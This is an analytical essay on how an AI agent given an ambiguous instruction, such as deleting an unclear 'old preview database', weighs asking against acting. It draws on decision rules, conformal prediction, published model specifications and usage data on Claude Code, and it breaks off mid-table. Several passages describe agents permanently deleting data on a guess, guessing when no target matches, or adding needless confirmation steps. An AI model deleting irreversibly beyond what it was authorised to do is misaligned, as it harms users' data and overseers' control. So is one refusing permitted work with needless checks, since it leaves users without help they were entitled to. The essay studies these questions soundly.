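How well this works depends on whether the user reads the message. Suppose again that the agent is 80% sure that `preview_march` is the right database, and that a correct deletion is worth +10 and a wrong one −30. The agent disconnects the database, tells the user, and deletes the data a week later unless the user objects. If it chose wrongly and the user objects in time, the only loss is a short interruption, worth −2. Let r be the probability that the user reads the message in time, and assume that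 a user who reads it answers correctly. If the agent instead asks for approval and the user misses the question, nothing happens, for a value of 0.

Asking and waiting: 8r

Stating the assumption and proceeding: 8 − 0.2 × (2r + 30(1 − r)) = 2 + 5.6r

| Chance that the user reads the message | Ask and wait | State and proceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.8 |
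| 10% | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The agent's guess is right four times out of five, while an unread question gets nothing done. Acting on the guess is better than asking whenever the chance that the user will read the question is below about 83%, even before counting the burden that questions place on users. This is a serious argument for acting when users are often away.

The advantage disappears if mistakes do more harm. If a wrong deletion were worth −50, asking would be better for any value of r, and an agent that proceeded would lose 2 on average when the user didn't read its message. It is unclear how often users read such messages. A sentence at the top of a short reply is more likely to be read than one near the end of a long report.

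If the agent deletes the data immediately, proceeding is worth 2 no matter how carefully the user reads, and asking is better if the user has more than a 25% chance of seeing the question.

Even a reversible action becomes hard to undo once later steps build on it. The agent's own actions can also create misleading evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed CLIPS so that it doesn't treat its own actions as clues to the person's goal. A database agent needs the same safeguard. If it disconnects `preview_march` and later finds nobody using that database, it shouldn't count this as confirmation that it chose the right one, because the disconnection may be why nobody is using it.

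### Several matches and no match

The case for acting is stronger when several targets match, because context often favours one of them. Suppose the three databases seem equally likely at first, but people used two of them last week and nobody has used `preview_march` for six months. If a user would be nine times as likely to call `preview_march` "old" as either of the others, its probability rises to 9 / (9 + 1 + 1), or about 82%. If nothing separates the three, each has a one-in-three chance of being the one the user meant, and deleting any of them is worth about −17. The agent can still prepare the deletion, but the user needs to choose the database.

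The methods behind this argument are less useful when no target matches. CLIPS starts with a list of possible goals and gives each the same initial probability. If the right goal isn't on the list, better reasoning about the others won't find it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) notes that inferring goals is generally hard when there are many possible goals or when it isn't clear what they are.

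Du and colleagues propose that an assistant should instead increase a person's ability to control their surroundings. In their example, a robot wrongly infers that a person wants to go through door B. An assistant following their proposal would open doors B and C to give the person more places to go. It would leave door A closed because the person can't fit through it, and door D closed because it leads to the same place as C. An agent that can't find the preview database could similarly give the user a list of what is on the server, with the owner and last use of each item. This approach would seldom favour deleting the nearest match, since a deletion usually leaves the user with fewer options.

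The nearest match may also be something the user never meant to touch. A request to delete a preview database could fit any of three preview databases, but it doesn't fit `staging_copy`, even if that is the only candidate. Somebody has kept `staging_copy` running, which is a reason to leave it alone. The best interpretation may be that there is nothing left to delete, so the agent should report this and stop.

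Other tasks leave more room to act. If a user asks an agent to restore the March backup and there isn't one, the user still lacks the data they wanted. The agent could restore the February backup to a separate folder, where it overwrites nothing, and tell the user it found no March backup.

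## The case for deciding by stakes, reversibility and delay

An agent that was 80% sure of its guess did better by asking in some of the examples so far and better by acting in others. Which was better depended on how much harm a wrong deletion would do and whether the user was around to answer. Some researchers conclude that an agent should estimate the downsides of stopping and of acting, then choose the option with the smaller downsides, rather than treat either as the default.

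### A calendar assistant with three choices

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opens a message, LookOut estimates how likely the user is to want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. Depending on that estimate, it does nothing, asks whether the user wants help, or drafts an appointment for the user to check.

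Horvitz compares these choices by their expected utility, another name for expected value. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of acting is:

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. Suppose the outcomes have these values:

| | User wants the service | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
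| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Doing nothing is then best when p is below 22%, asking is best between 22% and 89%, and acting is best above 89%. These thresholds depend on the user's situation. LookOut should act at a lower probability when the user is rushed, because they lose more if it fails to help, and at a higher probability when the user is concentrating on something else, because they lose more from an unwanted window. LookOut also waits longer before offering help with a long message, because Horvitz found that people wanted time to read.

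An agent with an ambiguous instruction faces a slightly different choice. For example, a user may ask it to delete a database without making clear which one. Deleting the wrong one may do far more harm than opening an unwanted calendar window, and doing nothing leaves the task unfinished. But the agent can still compare the expected downsides of each option.

### A rule for acting or asking

A simple version of the comparison tells the agent to act on its best interpretation when

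(1 − p)L < c + dt + (1 − a)M

and otherwise to ask. The symbols mean:

- p: the probability that the best interpretation is right
- L: the loss if it is wrong
- c: the cost of the user's attention
- d: the cost of each minute of delay
- t: the wait in minutes
- a: the chance that the user answers
- M: the cost of leaving the task undone

The left side is the expected loss from acting. The right side adds up the losses from the interruption, the wait and the risk that nobody replies. The rule assumes that any answer the agent gets is correct. L and M both measure how much worse the outcome is than if the agent had deleted the right database at once. In the earlier examples, where deleting the right database was worth +10 and deleting the wrong one −30, L would be 40 and M would be 10.

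Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the user meant `preview_march`, a wrong deletion would cost 500, and a question costs the user 10:

| Situation | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is certain to answer promptly | 0.2 × 500 = 100 | 10 | Ask |
| The same, but the agent can undo the deletion (L = 5) | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 10 | Act |
| Deletion is permanent, and an answer takes an hour at 2 a minute | 100 | 10 + 2 × 60 = 130 | Act |
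| Deletion is permanent, an answer would be prompt but has only a 50% chance of coming, and M = 60 | 100 | 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 | Ask |

The agent is equally confident in all four cases, so if it followed a rule based on confidence alone, it would make the same choice every time. If the deletion is permanent and an answer would come quickly, the agent should be more than 98% sure before it acts. If it can undo the deletion, asking is never worth a penalty of 10.

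In the third case, the agent permanently deletes a database on a guess that is 80% likely to be right. That makes sense only if waiting does as much harm as the case assumes, perhaps because the disk is full and customers can't place orders. Even then, asking is better if the answer comes within 45 minutes. An old preview database usually just takes up storage, so waiting an hour does almost no harm.

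The rule also omits halting, which has a loss of M. In the fourth case, halting would have a loss of 60, which is less than acting but more than asking. Halting matters more when the target is absent. Suppose the only candidate is `staging_copy`, the agent gives it a 3% chance of being what the user meant, and the agent can undo the deletion. Acting has an expected loss of 0.97 × 5 = 4.85, less than the 10 for asking, so an agent following the rule would delete a database that is almost certainly the wrong one. But if the old preview database is already gone, leaving the task undone does almost no harm, so halting has the lowest expected loss.

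### Choosing among questions

An agent often has several questions it could ask. Decision theorists call the expected improvement from an answer its *value of information*, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work from the 1950s and 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned it into a procedure for language models. The model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, and predicts how the user would answer each question. It then computes

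net value of a question = expected value after the answer − value of acting now − c

and asks the question with the highest net value. When no question has a positive net value, it acts.

One of Dong and colleagues' tests was a version of Twenty Questions in which a correctly guessed animal was worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis 10. In an example with the same penalty per question for both, the agent kept asking about the diagnosis after a rule based on confidence would have stopped. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score on the two tasks together, compared with the best of several simpler policies, which the researchers had tuned separately for each penalty.

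| Cost of a question | Value of information | Best simpler policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0.00 |

The procedure did well when the penalty for asking a question was low or moderate. At the highest penalty, it did worse than never asking, probably because the model overestimated how useful the answers would be. The experiments also gave the agent a fixed list of actions and questions, while an agent on a real server has to come up with its own.

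A question has no value if no answer could change what the agent does. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measure this with a planning benchmark. They define a missing fact's regret as the loss the agent risks, even with the safest plan, because it doesn't know whether the fact holds. In one task, which involves planning rides for two vehicles, learning that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 rather than 11:40 changes the best plan. Vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline has zero regret because learning it leaves the best plan unchanged, even though it sounds just as important.

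The four models tested asked questions that uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the plan and 32% to 41% of the facts that wouldn't, so their questions were poorly targeted.

Their study also bears on the assumption that answers are correct. When an agent submitted a wrong plan, people left out the fact needed to correct it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. A reply such as "No, that's not right" is true but doesn't tell the agent which database to delete. In the cost rule, it counts as a missing answer and lowers a.

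Some answers will be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper about agents that remember their users' preferences, models a question with a fixed cost and a chance of a wrong answer. Suppose the user is certain to reply but names the wrong database with probability e, and the agent obeys. The expected cost of asking in the first case becomes 10 + 500e, so asking is still better than acting if e is below 18%. The agent can do better by weighing the answer together with its other evidence, for instance by checking again when the user names a database that people were using an hour ago.

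### Conformal prediction

The cost rule needs a reliable probability, which a language model may not provide. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, addressed this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses cases with known answers to decide which options to keep open. Their system, KnowNo, was for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In one example, a person asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. The robot can't check which bowl the person means, but *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that KnowNo can still limit how often the robot gets such cases wrong.

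A language model proposes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and KnowNo keeps those above a threshold. The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, and asks a person to choose if there are several.

The threshold comes from calibration cases, which are instructions whose correct action people have already marked. For each one, KnowNo calculates

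s = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the correct action)

KnowNo sorts the N scores from lowest to highest and picks the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the error rate the user will accept and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If this score is q, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. With 99 calibration cases and an accepted error rate of 10%, q is the 90th score. If q is 0.7, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 30%.

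For the preview databases, probabilities of 82%, 9% and 9% would leave one option, so the agent would act. Probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33% would leave all three, so it would ask. The method guarantees that

P(the correct option is kept) ≥ 1 − ε

If the new instruction comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case KnowNo keeps the correct option.

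This doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate, because poor probabilities lead to more questions rather than more mistakes. In kitchen tasks with a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time with both PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Without help, PaLM 2's plans were right 62% of the time. GPT-3.5 was biased towards options labelled D and E, and KnowNo asked for help in 86% of cases with it, compared with 67% with PaLM 2.

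The guarantee also requires that new cases resemble the calibration cases, that the person answer faithfully, that the text given to the model describe the surroundings correctly, and that the robot be able to carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen, the robot running PaLM 2 completed only 76% of the tasks, since a good plan can still fail in execution. *INSIGHT* (2025), which studies when robots should call for help, likewise treats the guarantee as formally valid only when calibration and test cases come from the same distribution. A company that reorganises its servers may therefore need to recalibrate its agent.

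A 90% guarantee also doesn't mean that the agent is right 90% of the time when it acts alone. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the error rate for problems with two possible answers:

error rate when one option is left = (ε − P(no option is left)) / P(one option is left)

Suppose ε is 10%, and one option remains in half the cases while both remain in the other half. When both remain, the right one must be among them, so every error occurs when only one remains and the agent acts without asking. An agent could therefore meet its 90% guarantee and still delete the wrong database in 20% of the cases where it didn't ask.

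The set of remaining options can also be empty. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the case is unlike those the system has seen before. But an empty set doesn't always mean that the target is missing, because it can also occur when several options match equally well. KnowNo's probabilities add up to 100%, so if the threshold is 50%, three equally good databases with about 33% each will all fall below it. Ren and colleagues have the robot ask whenever the number of options isn't exactly one, which is the right response here too. Before it asks, the agent should check whether the candidates are all poor matches or all good ones.

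Stronger guarantees lead to more questions. Even with a target of only 75%, KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps when sorting toy food, and at least once in 92% of trials. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, train the model to leave fewer options open while keeping the guarantee, and report fewer requests for help than with other training methods. *Conf-Gen* (2026) uses conformal prediction to ensure, with a chosen probability, that a chatbot has asked enough clarifying questions before it answers. A higher probability also requires more questions.

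Conformal prediction limits how often an agent is wrong, but by itself it doesn't account for how much harm each mistake does. If a developer calibrates on all deletions together, the agent may be right 90% of the time overall while being nearly perfect on temporary files and much worse on databases. To account for stakes, the developer should calibrate permanent deletions separately and allow fewer errors on them.

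### Doing less while waiting

An agent can often reduce the harm a wrong guess would do by taking a smaller action. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when the user's goal is uncertain. If LookOut can determine that a message is about a meeting next week but not which day, it opens that week's calendar and lets the user choose.

The agent could archive the preview database, `preview_march`, instead of deleting it. Suppose archiving it causes a loss of 2 and having to restore it would add 5. The expected loss from archiving is then 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3, compared with 10 for asking and 100 for deleting it permanently.

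This assumes somebody notices a mistake before the archive expires. If the chance of that is only 90%, the average loss from a wrong choice is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 500 = 54.5. The expected loss from archiving rises to about 13, and asking is again the better choice. At 95% it is about 8, and archiving is better. A developer can improve these odds by keeping archives longer and testing that they restore properly, but an archive can't undo an email the agent has sent.

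The agent can also take the steps that every reading requires, like making the pie crust in the earlier example. A step qualifies only if it would do no harm under any plausible reading. Backing up all three databases qualifies, but disconnecting all three doesn't, because the user presumably wants two of them to keep running.

An agent can do other work to reduce the loss from waiting. In the full-disk example, it could first move old logs to another drive. If this lowers the loss from delay from 2 a minute to 0.2, the loss from waiting an hour for an answer falls from 120 to 12. The total loss from asking is then 22, well below the 100 for acting, and the agent no longer has to risk a permanent deletion.

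The agent also needs a plan for when no answer comes. LookOut withdraws an unanswered question, but waits longer if it estimates that the user probably wants its help. A database agent could finish the rest of the clean-up and leave its question where the user will see it later. It shouldn't treat silence as permission unless the user has agreed to that beforehand or the step is easy to undo.

### When the estimates are wrong

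Deciding this way depends on numbers that the agent may estimate badly, and an overconfident agent will skip questions it should ask, as it would in the off-switch game. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the raw confidence of language models is often unreliable. In tests by Dong and colleagues, the models' probabilities were reasonable for guessing animals but less accurate for medical diagnoses, where mistakes mattered more.

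When the stakes are high, the agent has to estimate its chance of being right precisely. If L is 500 and asking counts as a loss of 10, it has to tell a 97% chance from a 99% chance. A developer would need to see about 150 such choices in a row without a mistake to be fairly confident that the agent is right at least 98% of the time when it claims to be. Few developers will have that many comparable deletions to test. The agent may also misjudge L, and there is evidence that agents pay little attention to how far the damage could spread.

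For permanent actions, it is therefore safer for people to set the threshold than to let the agent calculate one each time. Horvitz allowed for this in LookOut, whose users could choose their own thresholds for asking and acting. A company could require the agent to ask before any permanent deletion with an unclear target, however sure the agent is, and let it use its judgement when it can restore the data. This is somewhat less efficient but makes the agent easier to predict.

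The right reading may also be missing from the agent's list. If the agent has found three preview databases on one server, its 80% estimate for `preview_march` may hold only if the user meant one of those three. If there is a 10% chance that the user meant a database on another server, the probability for `preview_march` falls to 72%, and the expected loss from deleting it rises from 100 to 140.

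Sampling more answers from the model doesn't always help. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) notes that conformal methods for answering questions build their candidate lists from a limited number of samples. Ren and colleagues prompted the model in 20 different ways, and in some cases it never chose the correct option, which therefore got a probability of zero. This is why KnowNo includes "an option not listed here", and why its guarantee covers cases where that option is correct. A question to the user should also allow for an unlisted answer, as in "Which of these three do you mean, or is it another one?"

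Rare losses are also hard to estimate. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 wrong deletions can be repaired for a loss of 5, but one destroys the only copy of a company's records, for a loss of a million. The average loss is about 1,005, and almost all of it comes from an outcome the agent has probably never seen. If the agent's guess has an 80% chance of being right, the expected loss from acting is about 201, so it should ask. But if it estimates L from the mistakes it remembers, it will use 5 and conclude that asking is a waste of time. The loss may also fall on people other than the user, and the user may have no reason to include it when choosing a threshold.

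Treating each decision separately can hide the risk that many copies of the same model make the same mistake at once. If 1,000 companies use the model and its mistakes are independent, an 80% success rate means about 200 wrong deletions, spread over time. But the copies may all misread "old" in the same way, and an update to the model could make them start doing so on the same day. Setting L at 5 assumes that a support team can restore the database, but the team may be unable to restore 1,000 at once, in which case L is higher. Asking another copy of the model to check the choice would add little protection, since it would probably make the same mistake. Asking even a few of the users could expose the misreading, and if the developer hears about their answers, it can correct the other copies too.

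## What published model specifications say

A model specification is a developer's published statement of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Both companies want an agent to work out what the user means, fill in ordinary details without asking, and be more cautious before taking an action that is hard to undo. Both documents rely on principles and examples rather than a formula for weighing a wrong guess against a delay, so the model still has to use its judgement in hard cases.

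OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made the latest revision because models take more consequential actions and so need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI's *Model Spec* of 27 October 2025 is therefore still a fair guide to how the company wants agents to handle ambiguity, although OpenAI has since changed the status of its rule on side effects.

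### Which rules a developer or user can override

OpenAI's Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. Root rules, the highest level, come only from the Spec, and developers and users can't change them. System rules rank next, and OpenAI can vary them between products. They are followed by instructions from developers who build on the models, and then by instructions from users.

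The Model Spec also contains defaults. A developer or user can override a user-level default only explicitly. Guidelines are weaker because context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the advice to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions was a guideline in the February 2025 version.

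| Guidance | Level and version | What a developer or user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording | Root (October 2025) | Nothing, though what they write is evidence of their intent |
| Act within an agreed scope | Root (October 2025) | They set the scope but can't remove the need for one |
| Control and communicate side effects | Root (October 2025), user (October 2026) | Since October 2026, either can override it explicitly |
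| Treat side effects as real, even in what looks like a test | Root (October 2026) | They can explicitly instruct the model otherwise |
| State assumptions and ask clarifying questions | Guideline (February 2025) | Either can override it, even implicitly |

thezvi was sorry to see the control of side effects lose its root status, but also passed on the opinion of Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that this changes little given what users could already do. A user could always widen the scope to include a deletion. The change may matter more when a developer writes a standing instruction such as "never ask before deleting", which can now override the default. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's log of changes, the new text also has clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals.

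### Unclear instructions

In the 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's example of a misunderstood task is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI advises the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. Deleting everything is right on only one reading of "clean up", while sorting the files into folders would be tolerable on most.

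OpenAI classed the desktop example as misaligned goals, separate from execution errors, in which the assistant understands the task but carries it out badly. The 2026 version puts both under failures that originate with the model. thezvi would have kept the distinction, and the two problems do have different remedies. Asking the user can keep an agent from choosing the wrong database, but not from mistyping the name of the right one.

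When a request is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. That suits a chatbot, whose user can ignore a bad guess. If an agent doesn't know what the user wants, it should err towards caution and minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

Taken literally, this standard would rule out nearly every permanent deletion. Suppose an agent is 99% sure which database the user meant, and a wrong deletion would cost 500. Deleting has an expected irreversible cost of 5 and asking has none, so the agent would have to ask. Under the cost rule from the previous section, the agent would delete the database, because 5 is less than the cost of a question, which is 10.

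OpenAI probably doesn't intend anything so strict. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says agents are expected to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects. The model should prefer actions it can reverse, but balance this against finishing the task quickly and well. OpenAI doesn't specify how to weigh these considerations, and describes its list as an aid for grey areas rather than a mechanical rule.

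OpenAI also explains why it doesn't just tell a capable model to be helpful and safe and let it work out the rest. A model sees only the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere. An agent about to delete `preview_march`, however intelligent, may have no way to find out whether the company still keeps nightly copies.

In its 2025 text, OpenAI tells the model to ask a question before any consequential action in some circumstances, such as when the user may have made a mistake by leaving out "not" or misremembering something. This is the closest the text comes to covering a missing target, since a user who asks the model to delete a database that doesn't exist has often misremembered what is on the server. But OpenAI also tells the model to assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, and to avoid trivial questions.

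The 2026 version warns equally against following instructions only literally and against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. Infobae describes an example in which a model helping someone compare job offers may use a preference the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

In another example, a user asks for chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby, and the model finds an old order in which the user mentioned a severe peanut allergy. The model should choose a restaurant, mention the allergy, and ask about adding a note before it places the order. OpenAI counts it as a mistake to order without raising the allergy or to send the restaurant a note about it without permission. thezvi agreed with the principle but found the case odd, because pad thai normally comes with peanuts. His broader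 complaint was that several considerations already support the answers in many of the new examples, so they teach little about difficult cases. A hard case would be one where an agent has to choose among three equally plausible databases and the user isn't available to answer questions.

### The agreed scope

OpenAI accepts that an agent can't ask for approval at every step, but requires the agent and the user to share an understanding of the agent's *scope of autonomy*. This scope covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable, and when the agent must pause for clarification or approval.

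In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March and tells the assistant to book everything. Before booking, the assistant lists what it plans to do. It states its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and proposes a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours. The user can correct all of this in one reply before the assistant spends any money. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports the same budget and time limit in the 2026 version.

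A product can also establish the scope without a conversation. If a user has turned on automatic code changes and asks the assistant to fix a memory leak, it can edit the code directly. OpenAI warns against scopes so narrow that users must approve trivial actions, because people may get used to approving everything. The high approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts suggests this is a real danger.

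Once the scope is set, the agent must stay within it, even if another action seems to be in the user's interest. It can ask for a wider scope but can't assume one. Each scope needs a shutdown timer, and when the timer runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. Any agents it delegates work to must follow the same limits.

A scope can still leave the target unclear. OpenAI suggests recording the scope with fields for allowed tools, restrictions on those tools, a deadline, a maximum cost, and free text. Software could enforce the deadline and the maximum cost, but a scope that allows the deletion command may allow it on any of the three preview databases.

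Advance permission doesn't cover every surprise. Clubic describes an agent that may pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but must still stop if something about the bank details gives it reason to. By the same reasoning, a user who lets an agent delete old preview databases without confirmation hasn't necessarily allowed it to guess which one the user meant when three match the request.

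### Side effects

Within its scope, OpenAI wants the agent to do no more than the task requires and to avoid bad surprises with lasting effects. It should prefer actions that are easy to undo, and those it can undo itself over those the user would have to undo. Before an irreversible step, it might back up the data, try a dry run, or record what it is doing and how to reverse it.

These precautions protect against different mistakes. A backup limits the damage from deleting the wrong database. A dry run shows whether a command would affect more than the agent expected, but it won't show that the user meant another database.

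OpenAI's main example is a request to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The approved reply offers to show the user a list before unsubscribing, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. In the disapproved reply, the assistant starts both tasks immediately. The approved reply is quite cautious, since the user explicitly asked for deletion. One justification is that the agent has to make many small judgements about which emails are promotional, and is likely to get some wrong.

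If an agent still doesn't know how the user would weigh side effects against speed or quality, OpenAI allows it to make reasonable assumptions, provided that the result would be acceptable in every plausible scenario and carries no significant risk that the user hasn't approved. This resembles the earlier plan to make the pie crust while Alice is at the office. An agent that applies the same test to an unclear target can back up all three databases, but it can't delete the one the user most likely meant.

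### When a program reads the reply

*On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the sections of the first Model Spec, including one on asking clarifying questions when necessary and another on the different needs of interactive chat and programmatic use. The two are connected because a person in a chat can answer a question, while a program may require a fixed format and fail when it receives a question instead.

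OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that when other software calls a model through its API, the model can't know whether there is a separate user behind the developer's program, or how its output relates to what such a user sees. An agent that a program starts every night may therefore write a question into a file that nobody opens. The developer can prevent this by telling the agent where to send questions or by reserving a field for them in the output.

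An output format with no field for reporting uncertainty puts pressure on the agent to guess. If a program accepts only the name of a database to delete, and three databases match the request, the agent can either pick one or break the format. A developer can avoid both by letting the agent return "cannot tell" along with the matches it found.

### Claude's constitution

CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* said OpenAI's latest revision echoed Anthropic's approach, since both companies write down the values that should guide their models. thezvi thought the difference was, if anything, growing, with OpenAI still relying on principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. However, the two companies give much the same practical advice on ambiguous instructions.

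In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. In the database example, Claude would be too literal if it stopped because the user wrote "databse", and too liberal if it found no preview database and deleted `staging_copy` because the user seemed to want a tidier server.

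Anthropic says more directly that stopping to wait for a person during a long autonomous task can waste a lot of time. It wants Claude to look for ways to avoid this, such as finding a way to put a question to someone, or making its choices clear and reversible, while it keeps working. But Anthropic also wants Claude to be especially careful about destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when an agent works alone. It thinks a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. This reasoning is close to the argument from stakes, though Anthropic doesn't put numbers on it.

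### The preview database under both documents

For the request to "delete the old preview database", the two documents lead to roughly these responses when the user is available:

| Matches | OpenAI | Anthropic | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Report it, and ask in case the user misremembered | Report it or ask, and leave `staging_copy` alone | How far to search first |
| One | Delete it, after a backup if possible | Delete it, perhaps after a pause to confirm | Whether the request itself counts as confirmation |
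| Three | Ask which one | Ask which one, and do other work meanwhile | How sure is sure enough to skip the question |

The specifications agree most clearly when nothing the agent finds matches the request. OpenAI wants a model to say so when it can't fulfil an instruction, then attempt the rest of the request. Clubic describes a similar case in the 2026 version, where a user wants a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means and the agent learns that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The agent mustn't invent a death in the family. It should admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. Likewise, an agent that can't find the database should say so instead of choosing a substitute just to have something to show.

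When only one database matches the request, it is still unclear whether the agent should check before deleting it. In the email example, OpenAI favours checking even after an explicit request to delete, and Anthropic's caution about destructive actions also suggests checking. But the agent has no candidates to choose between, and a user who has just asked for the deletion may find "Are you sure?" a trivial question. The better reading, which neither company spells out, is probably that the agent can go ahead if it has looked in the right place, can make a backup, and has seen nothing odd, such as colleagues using the database that morning.

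If three databases match and the user is available to answer, both approaches have the agent ask. If no user is available, both rule out permanently deleting the most likely match in ordinary circumstances, and both allow useful work such as backups. They may differ on whether the agent can act on a guess when the action is reversible. Anthropic suggests making choices clear and reversible, which could justify disconnecting `preview_march` and leaving a note. OpenAI also favors reversible actions, but it requires an assumption to be acceptable in every plausible scenario, which counts against disconnecting a database that colleagues may still be using.

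Neither company tells the agent how long to wait for an answer or whether a colleague may answer for the user. OpenAI's shutdown timer guarantees that the agent eventually stops, but whoever sets the scope has to choose when.

A strict scope can also make it harder for an agent to wait for the user when waiting is sensible. In the earlier example of a full disk, the agent moved old logs to another drive so that it had time to wait. If the user had authorised only the deletion of a database, moving the logs might need approval under OpenAI's rule, even though it is much safer than deleting the wrong data. A developer can avoid this by including a few harmless emergency measures in the scope from the start.

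### Whether the models comply

A model's actual behaviour can differ from the intended behaviour described in its specification. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec for models up to three months ahead of its current ones. It also acknowledges that training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and can't cover every unusual case. CNA reported that when OpenAI released the October 2026 version, it again said its current models don't fully reflect the text.

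*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests built from the Model Spec to measure the gap. The tests try to cover as many of the spec's assertions as possible with a small number of examples, and OpenAI charts compliance by section for successive models. OpenAI believes the results reflect broad, genuine improvement, though part of the gain comes from judging older models by newer rules. Each section's score combines different kinds of behaviour, so a model could raise its chain of command score by getting better at resolving conflicts between developers and users, without getting better at asking which of three databases to delete.

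## How deployed agents behave

Developers can test a model against a specification on prepared cases, but they need records of everyday use to learn how often an agent stops to ask questions during real work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two such records from late 2025 and early 2026. One covers Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish and see whether the agent or the user ended each stretch of work. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are individual requests a model makes to run a command or use a service, from agents that Anthropic's customers run on Claude. Anthropic can't group these calls into sessions.

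Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so Claude did most of the sorting. It rated the complexity of each goal, grouped the reasons for stopping and judged whether a person was involved. The researchers checked its ratings against internal data where they could, but a model that overlooked an ambiguity while working might overlook it again while classifying the session.

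### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic measures Claude Code's work in turns, which start when the agent begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An agent that guesses wrongly early in such a long turn may build a lot of later work on the guess.

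In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest. It also asked more often than people interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than their interruptions as goals became more complex.

Anthropic's post uses "more than twice as often" only to compare complex goals with simple ones. The software company Cosmic uses it to compare Claude with its users, and says that on the most complex goals Claude asked in 16.4% of turns while people interrupted in 7.1%. Those figures would give a ratio of about 2.3, but they are best treated as unconfirmed because they don't appear in the text of Anthropic's post, which says only that Claude asked more often.

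Even if they are right, the comparison with interruptions is weak evidence of whether Claude asks enough. The ratio of questions to interruptions rises when the agent takes more care, but also when users stop watching and so interrupt less.

Anthropic takes the increase in questions on complex goals as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, though it warns against overstating this. Part of the increase could come from longer tasks. An agent that asked questions at random, with a 1% chance at each step, would ask at least once in about 10% of ten-step tasks and 22% of 25-step tasks.

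### Why it stops

Anthropic also had Claude group the reasons for stopping, using samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common reasons why Claude Code stopped itself:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
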